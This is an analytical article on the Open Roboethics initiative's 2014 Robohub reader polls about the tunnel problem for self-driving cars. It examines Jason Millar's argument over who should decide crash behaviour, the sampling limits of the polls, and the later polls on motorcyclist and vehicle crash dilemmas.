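# The Open Roboethics initiative's 2014 tunnel problem poll on self-driving cars

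## The tunnel problem and the polls that led up to it

The tunnel problem is a thought experiment in which a self-driving car must kill either a child who has fallen in the road or its own passenger. Jason Millar, a philosopher who then taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, published it in June 2014. That month the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi), a volunteer think tank based in Vancouver, asked readers of the robotics news website Robohub what the car should do and who should decide.

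The tunnel problem follows an older family of cases, the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle kills. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated it, according to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). In Foot's original case, a trolley's brakes fail, and its driver can either stay on a track with five people on it or turn onto a track with one.

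Millar's version appeared in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), which Robohub ran on 11 June. You are riding in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road, quickly approaching a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across the road, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane, blocking the way into the tunnel. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall on either side of the tunnel and kill you. How should it react?

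Exactly one person dies either way, so comparing the number of deaths, which leads many people to choose the side track in Foot's case, does not help here. The possible victims also include the car's own user. The June text does not mention braking, but Millar's 2015 version in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine adds that the car cannot brake in time. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that for a real car in this situation, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. That counts against the tunnel problem as a forecast of what cars will face, but much less against using it to work out who may decide. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* compares complaining that such cases will not make cars better at avoiding harm with criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

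### Millar's argument

Millar observed that most of the debate in 2014 concerned how a car should behave in a crash it cannot avoid, but he wanted to know who should decide. That April he had presented a draft on the subject, *Proxy Prudence*, at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. Its abstract already separates two questions about a car that has swerved: on whose behalf was it acting, and on whose behalf should it have been acting?

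The June argument starts from the claim that the tunnel problem has no correct answer that a designer could apply in every similar case. Millar thinks an engineer choosing between always hitting the child and always sacrificing the passenger could only pick arbitrarily. His later paper, *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (2016), supports this with the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard cases. The horror of watching a child die counts against one option, while your own death and its effect on your family count against the other. Each option is better in some respects, and on Chang's account there seems to be no truth about which is better all things considered.

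For the passenger, the tunnel problem is also an end-of-life decision, and the settled practice in medicine is to leave such decisions to the patient. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. Doctors who impose a treatment without consent act paternalistically, which is wrong in medical ethics because it robs the patient of autonomy. Millar sees nothing about the tunnel that would exempt a designer from the same rule. A designer who fixes the outcome in advance makes a decision that belonged to the passenger, which Millar calls paternalism by design. Passengers would make different choices if they could decide for themselves. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child, an animal lover might hit the wall even to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would not swerve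 at all. Millar calls all of these choices reasonable.

Millar's 2015 article takes the idea further by describing the car as a moral proxy, something that carries out a moral decision on a person's behalf. If Google's engineers program a car to protect its passenger, Steve, whenever the car is not legally at fault, the car acts as Google's proxy, although Steve may believe that he ought to risk his own life for a child. Millar argues that keeping Steve out of the decision is paternalistic even if he agrees with Google's setting.

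It follows that popularity cannot justify a built-in answer, and Millar accepts this in his 2016 paper. Even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, he writes, designers would still lack the moral authority to hard-code that choice. This makes it slightly awkward for him to welcome an opinion poll, and he is careful to treat ORi's polls as an indication of what users expect and to warn designers against reading too much into them.

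Millar says in the June article that asking passengers for input on every possible crash would create unreasonable barriers to design and hold back a technology that should reduce crashes overall. His model is again the hospital, where staff must seek consent only in cases that warrant it. In the 2016 paper's example, an intensive care patient consents to a course of treatment, and a nurse may then decide how to administer various drugs without asking again until that course changes.

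Millar proposes a similar proportional test for designers, who should identify the features that take a moral choice away from the user and judge how much harm each could do to the body, the mind or the user's autonomy. The greater the potential harm, the more closely they should examine the feature and the more control they should give the user. His scale runs from giving the user minimal information and leaving the decision to designers, experts or policymakers, to giving the user detailed information and sole control over the setting. He offers no formula for the weighing, and he expects reviews of a new kind of case to reach different results under different local customs.

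### The child in the medical analogy

The analogy with informed consent fits a passenger who wants the car to swerve into the wall much better than one who wants it to go straight. The passenger who chooses the wall is giving up his own life, much as a patient who refuses chemotherapy mostly risks only herself, and a designer who overrules him looks a good deal like a doctor who resuscitates a patient against her wishes. But going straight would kill a child, and informed consent gives no patient the power to decide about somebody else's life.

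Millar's examples tend to be the easier cases, where the person choosing bears the risk. Steve may want to risk himself. Jane, in another hypothetical case, is dying of cancer and wants her doctors to deactivate her implanted defibrillator so that it will not shock her at the moment of death. Elsewhere in the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article, Millar considers the safety objection that patients might change their own settings hastily or by accident. He replies that this underrates patients, which is fair when the patient bears the risk.

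A commenter on *The Tunnel Problem* (2015), a post by the philosopher Roger Crisp on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, compared the choice to a case where two patients need the same life-saving organ and doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people in that position would keep the organ, the commenter argued, and most car owners would likewise protect themselves, so the decision must be collective or external, which implies government regulation. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022) leaves open whether a preference for the people inside the car could be justified. *What should AI see?* (2022) connects Millar's analogy with a European Commission expert group's advice to enable user choice and to go beyond take-it-or-leave-it agreements, but better consent from users doesn't help much here, because the child in the road hasn't agreed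 to anything.

Millar can accept the transplant case and keep his main conclusion. Even if one patient should not allocate the organ, it hardly follows that the company that makes the surgical instruments should. He argues along these lines in a short reply under the post, where he says he devised the tunnel problem to point out limits to engineers' moral authority and denies wanting owners to override safety settings for their own benefit.

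Millar's argument is vulnerable where it moves from saying the designer shouldn't decide to saying the passenger should. The reason he gave in 2015 was that the life of Steve, the passenger, is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. But the child's life is at risk too, so this reason doesn't favor Steve over the child. Lawmakers could take both lives into account, and the argument does little to show that they shouldn't decide instead. Millar's 2016 paper makes room for the child with the idea of a "moral user", meaning anyone whose moral landscape a technology affects. His examples are the physicians, paramedics and partner of a patient with a defibrillator, but a child lying in front of a car would seem to qualify. A designer who takes this idea seriously has to weigh the child's interests too, so the passenger's consent is no longer enough to settle what the car should do.

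Crisp himself objects to the claim that there is no right answer. Millar had dismissed as absurd, in a press article, a setting that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range. He finds it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer and that nobody yet knows it, though we know enough to rule out sexist answers. On that view, users might still choose their own settings, because nobody can show which of the remaining answers is correct.

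Crisp then argues, influenced by the work of the philosopher Will MacAskill, that other things equal, self-driving cars should kill the user and spare an innocent person in the way. He starts with an ordinary car and a human driver. Some people will say that driving on is unjust killing. Others will say that the driver may do so, since she is not responsible for the child's presence and has a right not to sacrifice herself. Few will say that she does wrong if she turns the wheel and dies. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should therefore sacrifice herself, and Crisp applies the same reasoning to the users and designers of self-driving cars. But he adds that somebody might step into the road on purpose to make a car swerve. If no program could tell such a person from an innocent one, he says, perhaps all cars should keep going.

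Millar has a reply about the range. Two options can be so different that neither is better overall while a third is plainly bad, so ruling out the sexist setting does not commit him to a hidden right answer about the other two. The argument from minimising wrongdoing is more troublesome for him, though it works best as advice to a person choosing a setting for her own car. Commenters under the post noticed its weak point, which is that few people would condone a car imposing the sacrifice as readily as a person choosing to die for a child. If imposing it may itself be wrong, a designer who programs every car to hit the wall has not clearly minimised the chance of wrongdoing. That is very nearly Millar's complaint about paternalism, but it does not show why the passenger alone should make the choice. Crisp's appeal to our ignorance of the right answer does not show this either, because the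 child's parents are no more ignorant than the passenger.

### ORi and its first polls

ORi existed to ask empirical questions, such as whether the people who would ride in these cars want the authority that Millar assigns them. AJung Moon, an engineering researcher at the University of British Columbia, founded it in 2012, according to the group, now called the Open Roboethics Institute. UBC Alumni Magazine's *Yesterday's Tomorrow* traces it to the first We Robot conference, held that April by the University of Miami School of Law. The conference programme, *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists a talk by Moon and four colleagues on "Open Roboethics", an online community meant to speed up changes in policy and design. Millar spoke on the same day. The institute thanks him among its founding members and advisors, and he became one of its directors when it incorporated in 2017, so the 2014 poll was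 not an outsider's test of his argument.

ORi's Robohub profile, *Open Roboethics Initiative*, describes the group's aim as bringing together people with a stake in robotics so that their feedback can inform design and policy. ORi polled Robohub's readers in a series that began with *Reader poll* (2014) on 29 April, and it planned to release a new questionnaire every other Tuesday.

The opening poll, on general attitudes, drew 114 responses, and ORi reported the results on 12 May in *What do people think about autonomous cars?* (2014). Asked for the main advantages of owning an autonomous car, 83% chose fewer traffic accidents, 77% chose saving the time and energy now spent on driving, and 71% chose easier travel for people without a licence. Two thirds (66%) would pay over $3,000 more for an autonomous car than for a conventional one, and only 5% would never buy an autonomous car. ORi compared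 these results with a 2010 study by the consultancy Accenture, in which 51% of people said they would not feel comfortable using an autonomous car. The two questions differ, and ORi also cautioned that most of Robohub's readers were technology enthusiasts or worked in the industry, a limitation that applies to every poll in the series.

The next poll followed up the point about licences and asked who should be allowed to ride alone. *Kids with wheels* (2014), published on 26 May, gives these answers:

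| Rider travelling alone | Yes | Yes, with conditions | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under the legal driving age | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| Senior who no longer has a licence | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Legally blind person | 58% | 5% | 37% |

None of these riders could legally take over the driving, so something else must explain the differences. ORi did not ask respondents for their reasons, but it guessed that they were picturing an emergency in which the car needs a human decision, and that they trusted an adult's judgement more than a child's. If that guess is right, it suggests that many readers did not yet think of the person in an autonomous car as only a passenger.

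*Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (9 June 2014) reported respondents' views on speeding and who should be blamed for it. 33% said that an autonomous car in a city should never exceed the limit, 21% would allow it up to 5 km/h over, and 11% up to 20 km/h over. Another 18% thought that autonomous cars should not have the same limits as human drivers. ORi also asked who should be responsible for the ticket if a car speeds on a highway while driving itself, with an adult passenger who does not own it. The manufacturer was chosen by 33%, the passenger by 24%, the owner by 14%, the car itself by 5%, and "other" by 24%. ORi overstated this result when it concluded that most people would blame the manufacturer.

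The "other" answers are more interesting for the tunnel problem. Most respondents who explained theirs wanted to hold responsible whoever had allowed the car to speed, for instance by changing a setting, whether that was the owner, the passenger or the manufacturer. Millar reasons similarly about proxies, since he also looks for the person who set the car to act as it did. Two days later, Robohub published his article with a link to ORi's next poll.

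## What the June 2014 poll asked and found

ORi launched the poll on 10 June, the day before Millar's article appeared. In a post of a few lines, Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), it asked what a car should do in such a situation and how its designers should program it to respond. Any reader could take part. ORi published the results on 23 June in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) and discussed the respondents' reasons a week later in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014).

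Respondents read Millar's scenario, in which they were the only person in the car. The main question was how the car should react. ORi also asked how hard that question was to answer and who should decide how the car responds, and it invited people to explain their choices of outcome and decision-maker.

ORi counted 20 women and 93 men, a total of 113 respondents, and 43% of respondents were between 25 and 34 years old. The true total may be slightly higher, because one respondent ORi quoted is numbered 114. The last column of the table uses a total of 113 to convert ORi's percentages into numbers of people.

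| Question | Answer | Share | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the car do? | Go straight and kill the child | 64% | 72 |
| | Swerve and kill the passenger | 36% | 41 |
| How hard was that to answer? | Easy | 48% | 54 |
| | Moderately difficult | 28% | 32 |
| | Difficult | 24% | 27 |
| Who should decide? | Passenger | 44% | 50 |
| | Lawmakers | 33% | 37 |
| | Manufacturer or designer | 12% | 14 |
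| | Other answers, which ORi did not break down | 11% | 12 |

Nearly half the respondents called the choice easy, including 47% of those who wanted the car to go straight and 51% of those who wanted it to swerve. ORi's team had expected most people to find it difficult, and Millar had written that philosophers use such cases because they are so hard to answer. ORi inferred from the responses that people on both sides were fairly confident, and that whoever programs these cars probably can't ignore the minority who would swerve.

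This is less of a problem for Millar than it seems, because each person may find their own answer obvious even if no answer is correct for everybody. Respondents also had nothing to lose from an imaginary death, so by "easy" they may only have meant that the question took a few seconds to answer.

ORi also noticed that no respondents aged 45 or over wanted lawmakers to decide, although many younger respondents did. It did not report how many people were in the older group. If there were only a handful, the result is weak evidence of a difference between generations. Even if a third of older readers in general would choose lawmakers, a group of seven would include none of them about 6% of the time.

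### The reasons people gave

ORi sorted the written explanations into categories and published the share of each. Among people who wanted the car to go straight, the most common reason (32%) was that the child was at fault for being in a dangerous place. Another 20% said a car should always put its passenger first, some of them because they would own it. One wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." A further 13% wanted the passenger to come first because people would otherwise trust the cars less and buy fewer of them, which would leave society worse off. Another 13% said they liked living and would always choose their own life. A few argued that an adult's life is worth more economically than a child's (5%) or that swerving might cause a larger accident (2%).

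The ranking depends partly on how finely ORi divided the answers. If it had combined the two passenger-first groups, they would have made up 33% and narrowly exceeded the share who cited the child's fault. The emphasis on fault also ties the 64% closely to this story, in which the child tries to run across a mountain road. These respondents would have had much less reason to go straight if another car had knocked the child into the lane.

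Of those who chose to swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons, such as always putting a child's life before their own. Another 14% cited the years the child had left to live, and 14% thought the car should do what a person would do, which they assumed was to swerve. Eleven percent said that passengers accept a kind of risk contract by getting into the car, and the same share cited guilt. "The passenger has to live with their choice," one respondent wrote, apparently referring to a passenger who survives.

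The last 14% of those who chose to swerve gave no reason and said instead that the car should be able to slow down in time. Some of the altruists thought that an adult inside a car would have a chance of surviving the wall, although the scenario rules that out. It is hard to know how many of these respondents would still have swerved if they had accepted that they would die, so 36% may overstate the share willing to sacrifice themselves.

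Many of the reasons given on both sides concern how cars in general should behave. Worries about sales involve the whole market, and the idea of a risk contract applies to everyone who gets into such a car. One respondent wanted a consistent priority because it would make cars predictable. Millar describes the tunnel problem as a deeply personal moral question for whoever is in the car, but many of his respondents seem to have treated it as a policy question.

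Of the reasons given for choosing the passenger as the decision-maker, 55% appealed to the freedom to make life-and-death decisions, 14% to distrust of the technology, 12% to the passenger being the most affected, and 10% to ownership. People who preferred lawmakers mentioned fairness and impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%), the need for one standard set of rules (27%), and the view that this is a legal matter and therefore the lawmakers' job (12%). Most of those who chose manufacturers thought that manufacturers have the necessary expertise (63%), while 13% said that lawmakers should never be trusted.

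These percentages come from very few people. ORi did not report how many explanations it sorted, but the percentages narrow the number down, assuming each explanation went into one category. About 14 people chose manufacturers, but 63% and 13% cannot both be shares of 14. They fit five and one out of eight, so probably only one person expressed distrust of lawmakers. About 41 people chose swerving, but the percentages for that group fit 28 or 36 explanations, not 41. That would mean there were 10 or 13 altruists.

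### What 113 answers can support

ORi published no margins of error, and there is a good case for leaving them out. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the usual margin applies only when everyone in the population had a known, non-zero chance of being sampled, which excludes opt-in online polls. Langer (2026), in a talk at AAPOR's conference, quoted the association's statement that a sampling margin for a self-selected sample is "misleading". Since 2015, however, AAPOR's code has allowed researchers to publish measures of precision for such samples, and AAPOR (2016) asks those who do to state their assumptions and whether they tested them.

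The margin of error depends on the assumption that the 113 respondents were a simple random sample from some larger group, such as all the Robohub readers who might have answered. Nobody has tested this assumption. If it holds, the margin describes how much the results could have differed by chance if ORi had reached a different 113 of those readers.

For a single share $p$ among $n$ respondents, Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the standard formula at the 95% level. With the 64% who would go straight, it gives

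$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{113}} \approx 0.089$$

or about 9 percentage points. The range runs from 55% to 73%, all of it above half, so the majority for going straight is unlikely to be an accident of who happened to answer that fortnight.

Passengers led lawmakers by 11 points, which is more than 9, but comparing those two numbers would be a mistake. Both shares can vary, and one person who switches from passengers to lawmakers narrows the gap twice over, by lowering one share and raising the other. Le and colleagues therefore use a separate formula for the gap between two answers to the same question:

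$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.44+0.33-0.11^2}{113}} \approx 0.16$$

Passengers led lawmakers by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Among the larger group of readers, passengers might be as many as 27 points ahead or lawmakers as many as 5. With the same percentages, ORi would have needed roughly 240 respondents for the lead to exceed its margin of error.

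The low support for manufacturers and designers is much more certain. They received 12% of the votes, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Lawmakers, in second place, led them by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The poll therefore gives fairly clear evidence that these readers did not want the companies to decide, but it doesn't clearly show whom they most wanted instead.

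Millar put it more strongly that August. Stokes (2014), in *The ethics of driverless cars*, a news item from Queen's University, where Millar was a doctoral student, quotes him as saying that a "near majority" thought the passenger should have the right to decide. That overstates the passenger's 44%, since the 33% for lawmakers is within the margin of error. Millar also told Stokes that he was really surprised by how many people would trust politicians and lawmakers with a life-and-death situation. He said some of them just wanted somebody else to make the decision for them. If so, there can't have been many, since the four reasons that ORi reported for choosing lawmakers account for 96% of the total.

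### Who answered, and what they had in front of them

Robohub's readers chose whether to take part, and no formula can measure how the respondents differ from readers who didn't, let alone from people who never visit a robotics website. The most visible difference from the public is that 82% of respondents were men.

A Czech survey gives some idea of how much that might matter. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) put a very similar dilemma to people recruited online, through broadcasts and by email at their university. When respondents imagined themselves in the car, 24 of 69 women chose their own death over a stranger's, compared with 23 of 107 men. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the difference is real and also applies to Robohub, the share choosing to swerve would have been about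 4 percentage points higher in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, and ORi's majority would have shrunk to around 60%.

The readers' interest in robotics is harder to correct for because it could have skewed the result in either direction. People who work with robots may trust engineers more than the public does, in which case fewer than 12% of the public would want manufacturers to decide. But people who know the technology well may also be more aware of what engineers shouldn't decide. The poll doesn't show which effect is stronger, and larger surveys of the dilemma are a better guide to public opinion.

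The wording probably affected the result too, because it put every respondent in the car. Mayer, Bell and Buchner tested the effect of perspective in four online experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021). They randomly assigned each person to think as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and showed them sketches of an autonomous car that had to hit either an obstacle, killing whoever was inside, or the people on the road. In every experiment, those in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger. In the last one, with one life at stake on each side, most pedestrians and observers wanted to sacrifice the passenger and most passengers did not.

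Zackova and Romportl found no such effect. They asked half of their respondents to imagine sitting in the car and the other half to imagine voting on a rule for all cars. Of those who imagined being in the car, 73.3% would have killed the pedestrian, compared with 79.7% of the voters. This difference is in the opposite direction from the German one and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The German experiments are better evidence here because they were larger, each person judged about 16 scenes, and a line under every picture reminded people of their role. The Czech voters had no role in the crash, and many of them were drivers who may have pictured themselves behind the wheel anyway. Zackova and Romportl suggest a similar explanation for why drivers tended to find the voting version harder than non-drivers did.

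ORi's 64% is best read as an answer to what people want from a car when they are inside it. That suits Millar's purpose reasonably well, since he wanted to know what users expect. The passenger's perspective is more of a problem for the question of who should decide, because respondents had just imagined dying in the passenger seat when they were asked whether the passenger should have the choice, and nobody answered as the child's parent.

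Some respondents had also read Millar's argument for letting passengers decide. In the article that linked to the poll, he responded to the assumption that designers should make the choice by writing, "I'd like to convince you otherwise." The link came right after the scenario and before the comparison with medicine, so readers who clicked it immediately would have missed most of his argument. Readers who came from ORi's own post saw a question about how designers should program the cars, which if anything takes the designers' role for granted. ORi did not report how many respondents came from each page. The article could plausibly have produced some of the passengers' 11-point lead, which was already within the margin of error.

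Millar then helped to analyse the answers, and both results posts credit him alongside Moon and three colleagues from ORi. His involvement hardly matters for the multiple-choice questions, where the analysis is mostly counting. It could matter for the written reasons, because the team had to group the answers, and ORi described no check by a person without a stake in the argument. The largest category among supporters of passengers, the freedom to make life-and-death decisions, is very close to Millar's own position. Respondents may have reached it independently, picked it up from his article, or said something vaguer that the team put in that category.

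### Limits on designers

ORi concluded on 30 June that the results, in line with Millar's article, tend to suggest limits to the decisions that designers and manufacturers should make on behalf of users. The Open Roboethics Institute's own copy of the post, *My (autonomous) car, my safety*, uses "can" instead of "should". The poll supports a version of the "can" claim, because many of these readers would probably have objected if a company had settled the tunnel problem by itself and said so.

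A poll alone cannot establish what designers should do. Millar accepts that popular support cannot give designers the authority to build in an answer, and if that is right, a lack of support cannot remove it either. His argument against paternalism by design would be just as strong or weak if 80% of Robohub's readers had been happy to leave everything to the engineers.

The people who rejected designers also disagreed about why. Supporters of the passenger mostly wanted freedom of choice, as Millar does. Supporters of lawmakers wanted impartial decisions and uniform rules, which are also reasons not to let passengers choose. A law that made every car swerve would overrule an unwilling passenger just as a manufacturer's setting would. Together, the two groups make up the 77% who wanted someone other than the manufacturer to decide, but only the first group was defending the user's right to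 choose.

The question may have made the options look more opposed than they are. Lawmakers could set limits and let passengers choose within them, or manufacturers could offer different settings and let customers pick. One respondent came close to the second idea, pointing out that a person who buys one company's car over another's may already be making a moral choice. The poll also didn't let respondents leave the outcome to chance. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll participants choose random chance over informed decision* reported that this option was popular when ORi asked about a different crash in July.

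ORi compared people's preferred outcome with how difficult they found the decision, and their age with their choice of decision-maker. It did not publish how preferred outcome related to choice of decision-maker, although it had the answers to both questions. If most people who wanted the passenger to decide also wanted the car to go straight, many of them may have chosen the passenger because they wanted the car to protect them. If people who wanted the car to swerve were just as likely to want the passenger to decide, that would be better evidence that people valued the choice itself.

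## ORi's later polls and surveys, 2014 to 2020

On 8 July 2014, ORi opened another poll about an unavoidable crash, this time one in which a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists. The idea came from Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. Robohub cited his recent article in Wired when it announced the poll. Millar had argued that the passenger should decide in the tunnel because the passenger's own life is at risk. That reason does not apply when the people at risk are two motorcyclists, and ORi reported asking only what the car should do, not who should decide.

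### Lin's crash dilemmas

Lin was writing about crash-optimization algorithms, software that decides in advance what a car hits when a crash cannot be avoided. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second. But as Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out, an autonomous car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, gives a primitive version of the calculation:

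$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x|X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of a particular path, $s(x)$ is the severity of one of those outcomes, and $P(x|X)$ is its probability. The car calculates the total for every path and takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall thinks estimating the probabilities is harder technically, but assigning the severities is harder morally because somebody has to put death, injury and damaged property on a single scale.

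The helmet dilemma shows where this can lead. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) describes a car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The car's occupants are about equally safe either way. Suppose, using invented figures, that the impact would kill the rider with the helmet 60% of the time and the other rider 90% of the time. If only deaths count, the car swerves into the rider with the helmet, because that results in 0.6 expected deaths rather than 0.9.

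That seems unfair, since the algorithm would steer the car into the rider because she wore a helmet to protect herself. It could also be bad policy. An essay in Zócalo Public Square, which credits the case to Goodall, cites a US government estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%. The essay's author rides a motorcycle and might stop wearing a helmet if it made him a target. If enough riders did the same, a rule meant to save lives in very rare crashes would lead to more deaths in ordinary ones.

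Some people will think the other rider deserves to be hit for being reckless, but Lin observes that designers who aim at him for that reason are making a judgement about justice, not just reducing harm.

Lin's other case for the poll replaces the motorcyclists with an SUV and a compact car. A car that puts other people's safety first should hit the SUV, which can better absorb the impact, while a car that puts its own occupants first should hit the lighter compact car. Lin compares both strategies to targeting. Under the first strategy, people would bear extra risk for caring about safety or having a large family to transport, and buyers might avoid brands known for safe cars.

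Lin is not satisfied with the obvious solutions. Simply braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind. Choosing at random means choosing between lives without deliberation, even though there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. Ignoring the helmet may not be enough either. In a passage ORi quoted from the Wired article, Lin warned that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to use information that would have saved a life, so its cars might need to avoid collecting that information.

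Lin's 2016 chapter also has a case that ORi did not use and that is much closer to Millar's. Your car is on a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children appears partly in your lane. Hitting the bus endangers 30 people, including its driver and you, whereas going over the cliff kills only you. If the average risk of death in the collision exceeds one in 30, a car that minimises expected deaths will drive off the cliff. Lin accepts that this might be the right choice for a driver, but he objects to a machine making it without the driver's consent or even a warning.

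### What readers chose in July

ORi published these results on 21 July in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014):

| What the car should do | Two motorcyclists | SUV and compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Choose at random | 3% | Not reported |
| Have no ability to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better-protected party | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less-protected party | 10% | 3% |

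ORi added the first two answers about motorcyclists together and concluded that almost half of the participants were advocating random chance. This overstates the result, since only 3% asked for a random choice. The other 45% wanted the car to brake in its lane, where it would hit whoever was in front of it, but at a lower speed. Some of them may have hoped that braking would prevent the crash, as several people did in answering the tunnel problem.

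More recent evidence suggests that people do distinguish between doing nothing and drawing lots. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 102 people what a car with faulty brakes should do if it must kill one of two people who differ in age, gender or social status. Respondents could pick a victim or choose a third option that ignored these characteristics. They chose the third option 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim. The researchers think people prefer inaction because it involves no deliberate decision to kill. Lin similarly told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that letting someone die is a lesser evil than killing.

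The gap between braking and random choice was much wider in ORi's poll, at 42 points, but ORi made people choose between the two, while Paulo and colleagues never offered both at once. Many of the people who chose braking in ORi's poll might have accepted a random choice if braking had not been an option.

The 30% who did not want cars to detect helmets chose the answer that best addresses Lin's worry about liability, because nobody can blame a manufacturer for ignoring information its cars never had. This would be hard to put into practice, because a camera good enough to recognise a motorcyclist will probably also record the helmet. A manufacturer may only be able to stop the software from detecting it.

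Hitting the better-protected party was ten times as popular when the choice was between an SUV and a compact car as when it was between motorcyclists with and without helmets. ORi suggested that this was because driving a compact car isn't wrong, whereas a rider with a helmet is behaving more responsibly than one without. Respondents may also have considered the amount of harm, since it is much easier to imagine an SUV's occupants walking away from a crash than a motorcyclist, even one with a helmet.

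ORi then asked whether a car that could detect lawbreakers should always hit them rather than people obeying traffic laws. 70% said this was not OK and 20% said it was. Although the child's fault was the most common reason for going straight in the tunnel poll, it accounted for only 32% of the explanations from the 64% who wanted to go straight, or about a fifth of all respondents if the explanations were typical. Opinion may therefore not have changed between the two polls.

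### Why support for passengers fell

The last result in the July post was about a general rule for unavoidable crashes. Of the respondents, 52% wanted to minimise overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out, 20% wanted to protect pedestrians at the passengers' expense, and 13% wanted the opposite. ORi found this surprising so soon after 64% had chosen to save the passenger in the tunnel problem, and said that explaining it would take more detailed investigation.

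ORi did not publish the number of respondents, but its percentages imply a minimum. If everyone answered the helmet question and ORi rounded to whole numbers, it would take at least 58 people to produce both a 2% and a 3%. With 58 respondents, treated as a random sample of readers, the 52% has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 113 respondents, as in the tunnel poll, it would still be 9 points. So the compromise may not have had majority support among readers. The 7-point lead of pedestrians over passengers could also be due to chance, but the difference between 64% and 13% is far too large to be explained that way.

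The extra option must explain much of the difference between 64% and 13%. The tunnel problem offers no way to share the harm, and someone could want cars to spread harm where possible but still want to survive when it isn't. Paulo and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that force a choice between two victims, since these cannot reveal a preference for treating both impartially. But the extra option is unlikely to explain all of the difference. For that, about three quarters of the people who chose the compromise or gave an answer that ORi did not report would have had to side with the passenger when forced to choose.

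The wording probably explains some of the remaining difference. In June, swerving meant "killing you", as Robohub put it, while the July question was about passengers in general. When Mayer, Bell and Buchner tested this change of perspective in Germany, it had an effect in the same direction. The tunnel story also had a child who ran into the road, whereas the July question gave no reason to blame the pedestrians.

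A change in who answered seems less likely to explain much of the drop. ORi did not report how many people took both polls, but it recruited respondents through the same website only a few weeks apart. The readership would have had to change enormously to reduce support for passengers by 51 points. ORi could have tested these explanations by giving the same readers both questions, but its next poll asked whether they would miss driving.

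The compromise option was also ambiguous, because minimising harm and spreading it are different aims. A car that hits the rider with the helmet may minimise total harm, but it puts all of that harm on one person. ORi noticed that its readers had rejected informed decisions in the two specific crashes, then chosen a general rule that seems to need a lot of information. If many of them chose the rule because spreading harm sounded fair, their answers are more consistent than they appear.

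### The remaining polls of 2014

Five other polls that summer covered less drastic matters. In Robohub's *How do you want to interface with your autonomous car?* (2014), 77% wanted the car to alert them by voice or sound when it departed from its plan, and 73% wanted to give it instructions by touch screen. Equal shares (69% each) wanted to choose the route and to choose how the car alerted them, and 70% wanted to see what the car could see, mostly for reassurance. In Robohub's *Readers split on whether they will miss driving their non-autonomous car* (2014), readers divided evenly on the question, and those who would miss driving mentioned control and pleasure.

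The August poll on empty cars and drunk passengers is more relevant to who should decide. ORi reported in Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn't need your input* (2014) that 80% of respondents would allow an empty car to drive around a city. 94% would let an adult under the influence of alcohol or drugs ride alone in a car that never needed human input, but 77% were opposed if the car sometimes needed it. This supports ORi's guess in May that people had objected to children riding alone because they imagined an emergency that required a human decision.

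It also complicates the idea of letting the passenger decide. By the standard most of these readers applied, a car should not ask a drunk passenger to choose between his own life and a child's at the tunnel, because he is no more fit to make that choice than to drive. Letting him choose a setting earlier, while sober, would avoid this problem and is closer to what Millar had in mind.

ORi finished the series in September. Robohub's *Readers support cars that communicate and self-organize* (2014) reported that 85% of respondents supported cars that communicate and organise themselves, although 53% saw a risk to privacy. The final poll, in Robohub's *Impact of robocars perceived as net positive even if jobs are displaced* (2014), found that 73% expected autonomous cars to displace more jobs than they created, but 90% expected a positive effect on society. ORi reported that only one participant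 (2%) expected a negative effect, which implies that about 50 people took part, less than half as many as had answered the tunnel poll.

### The surveys with the Korea Transport Institute

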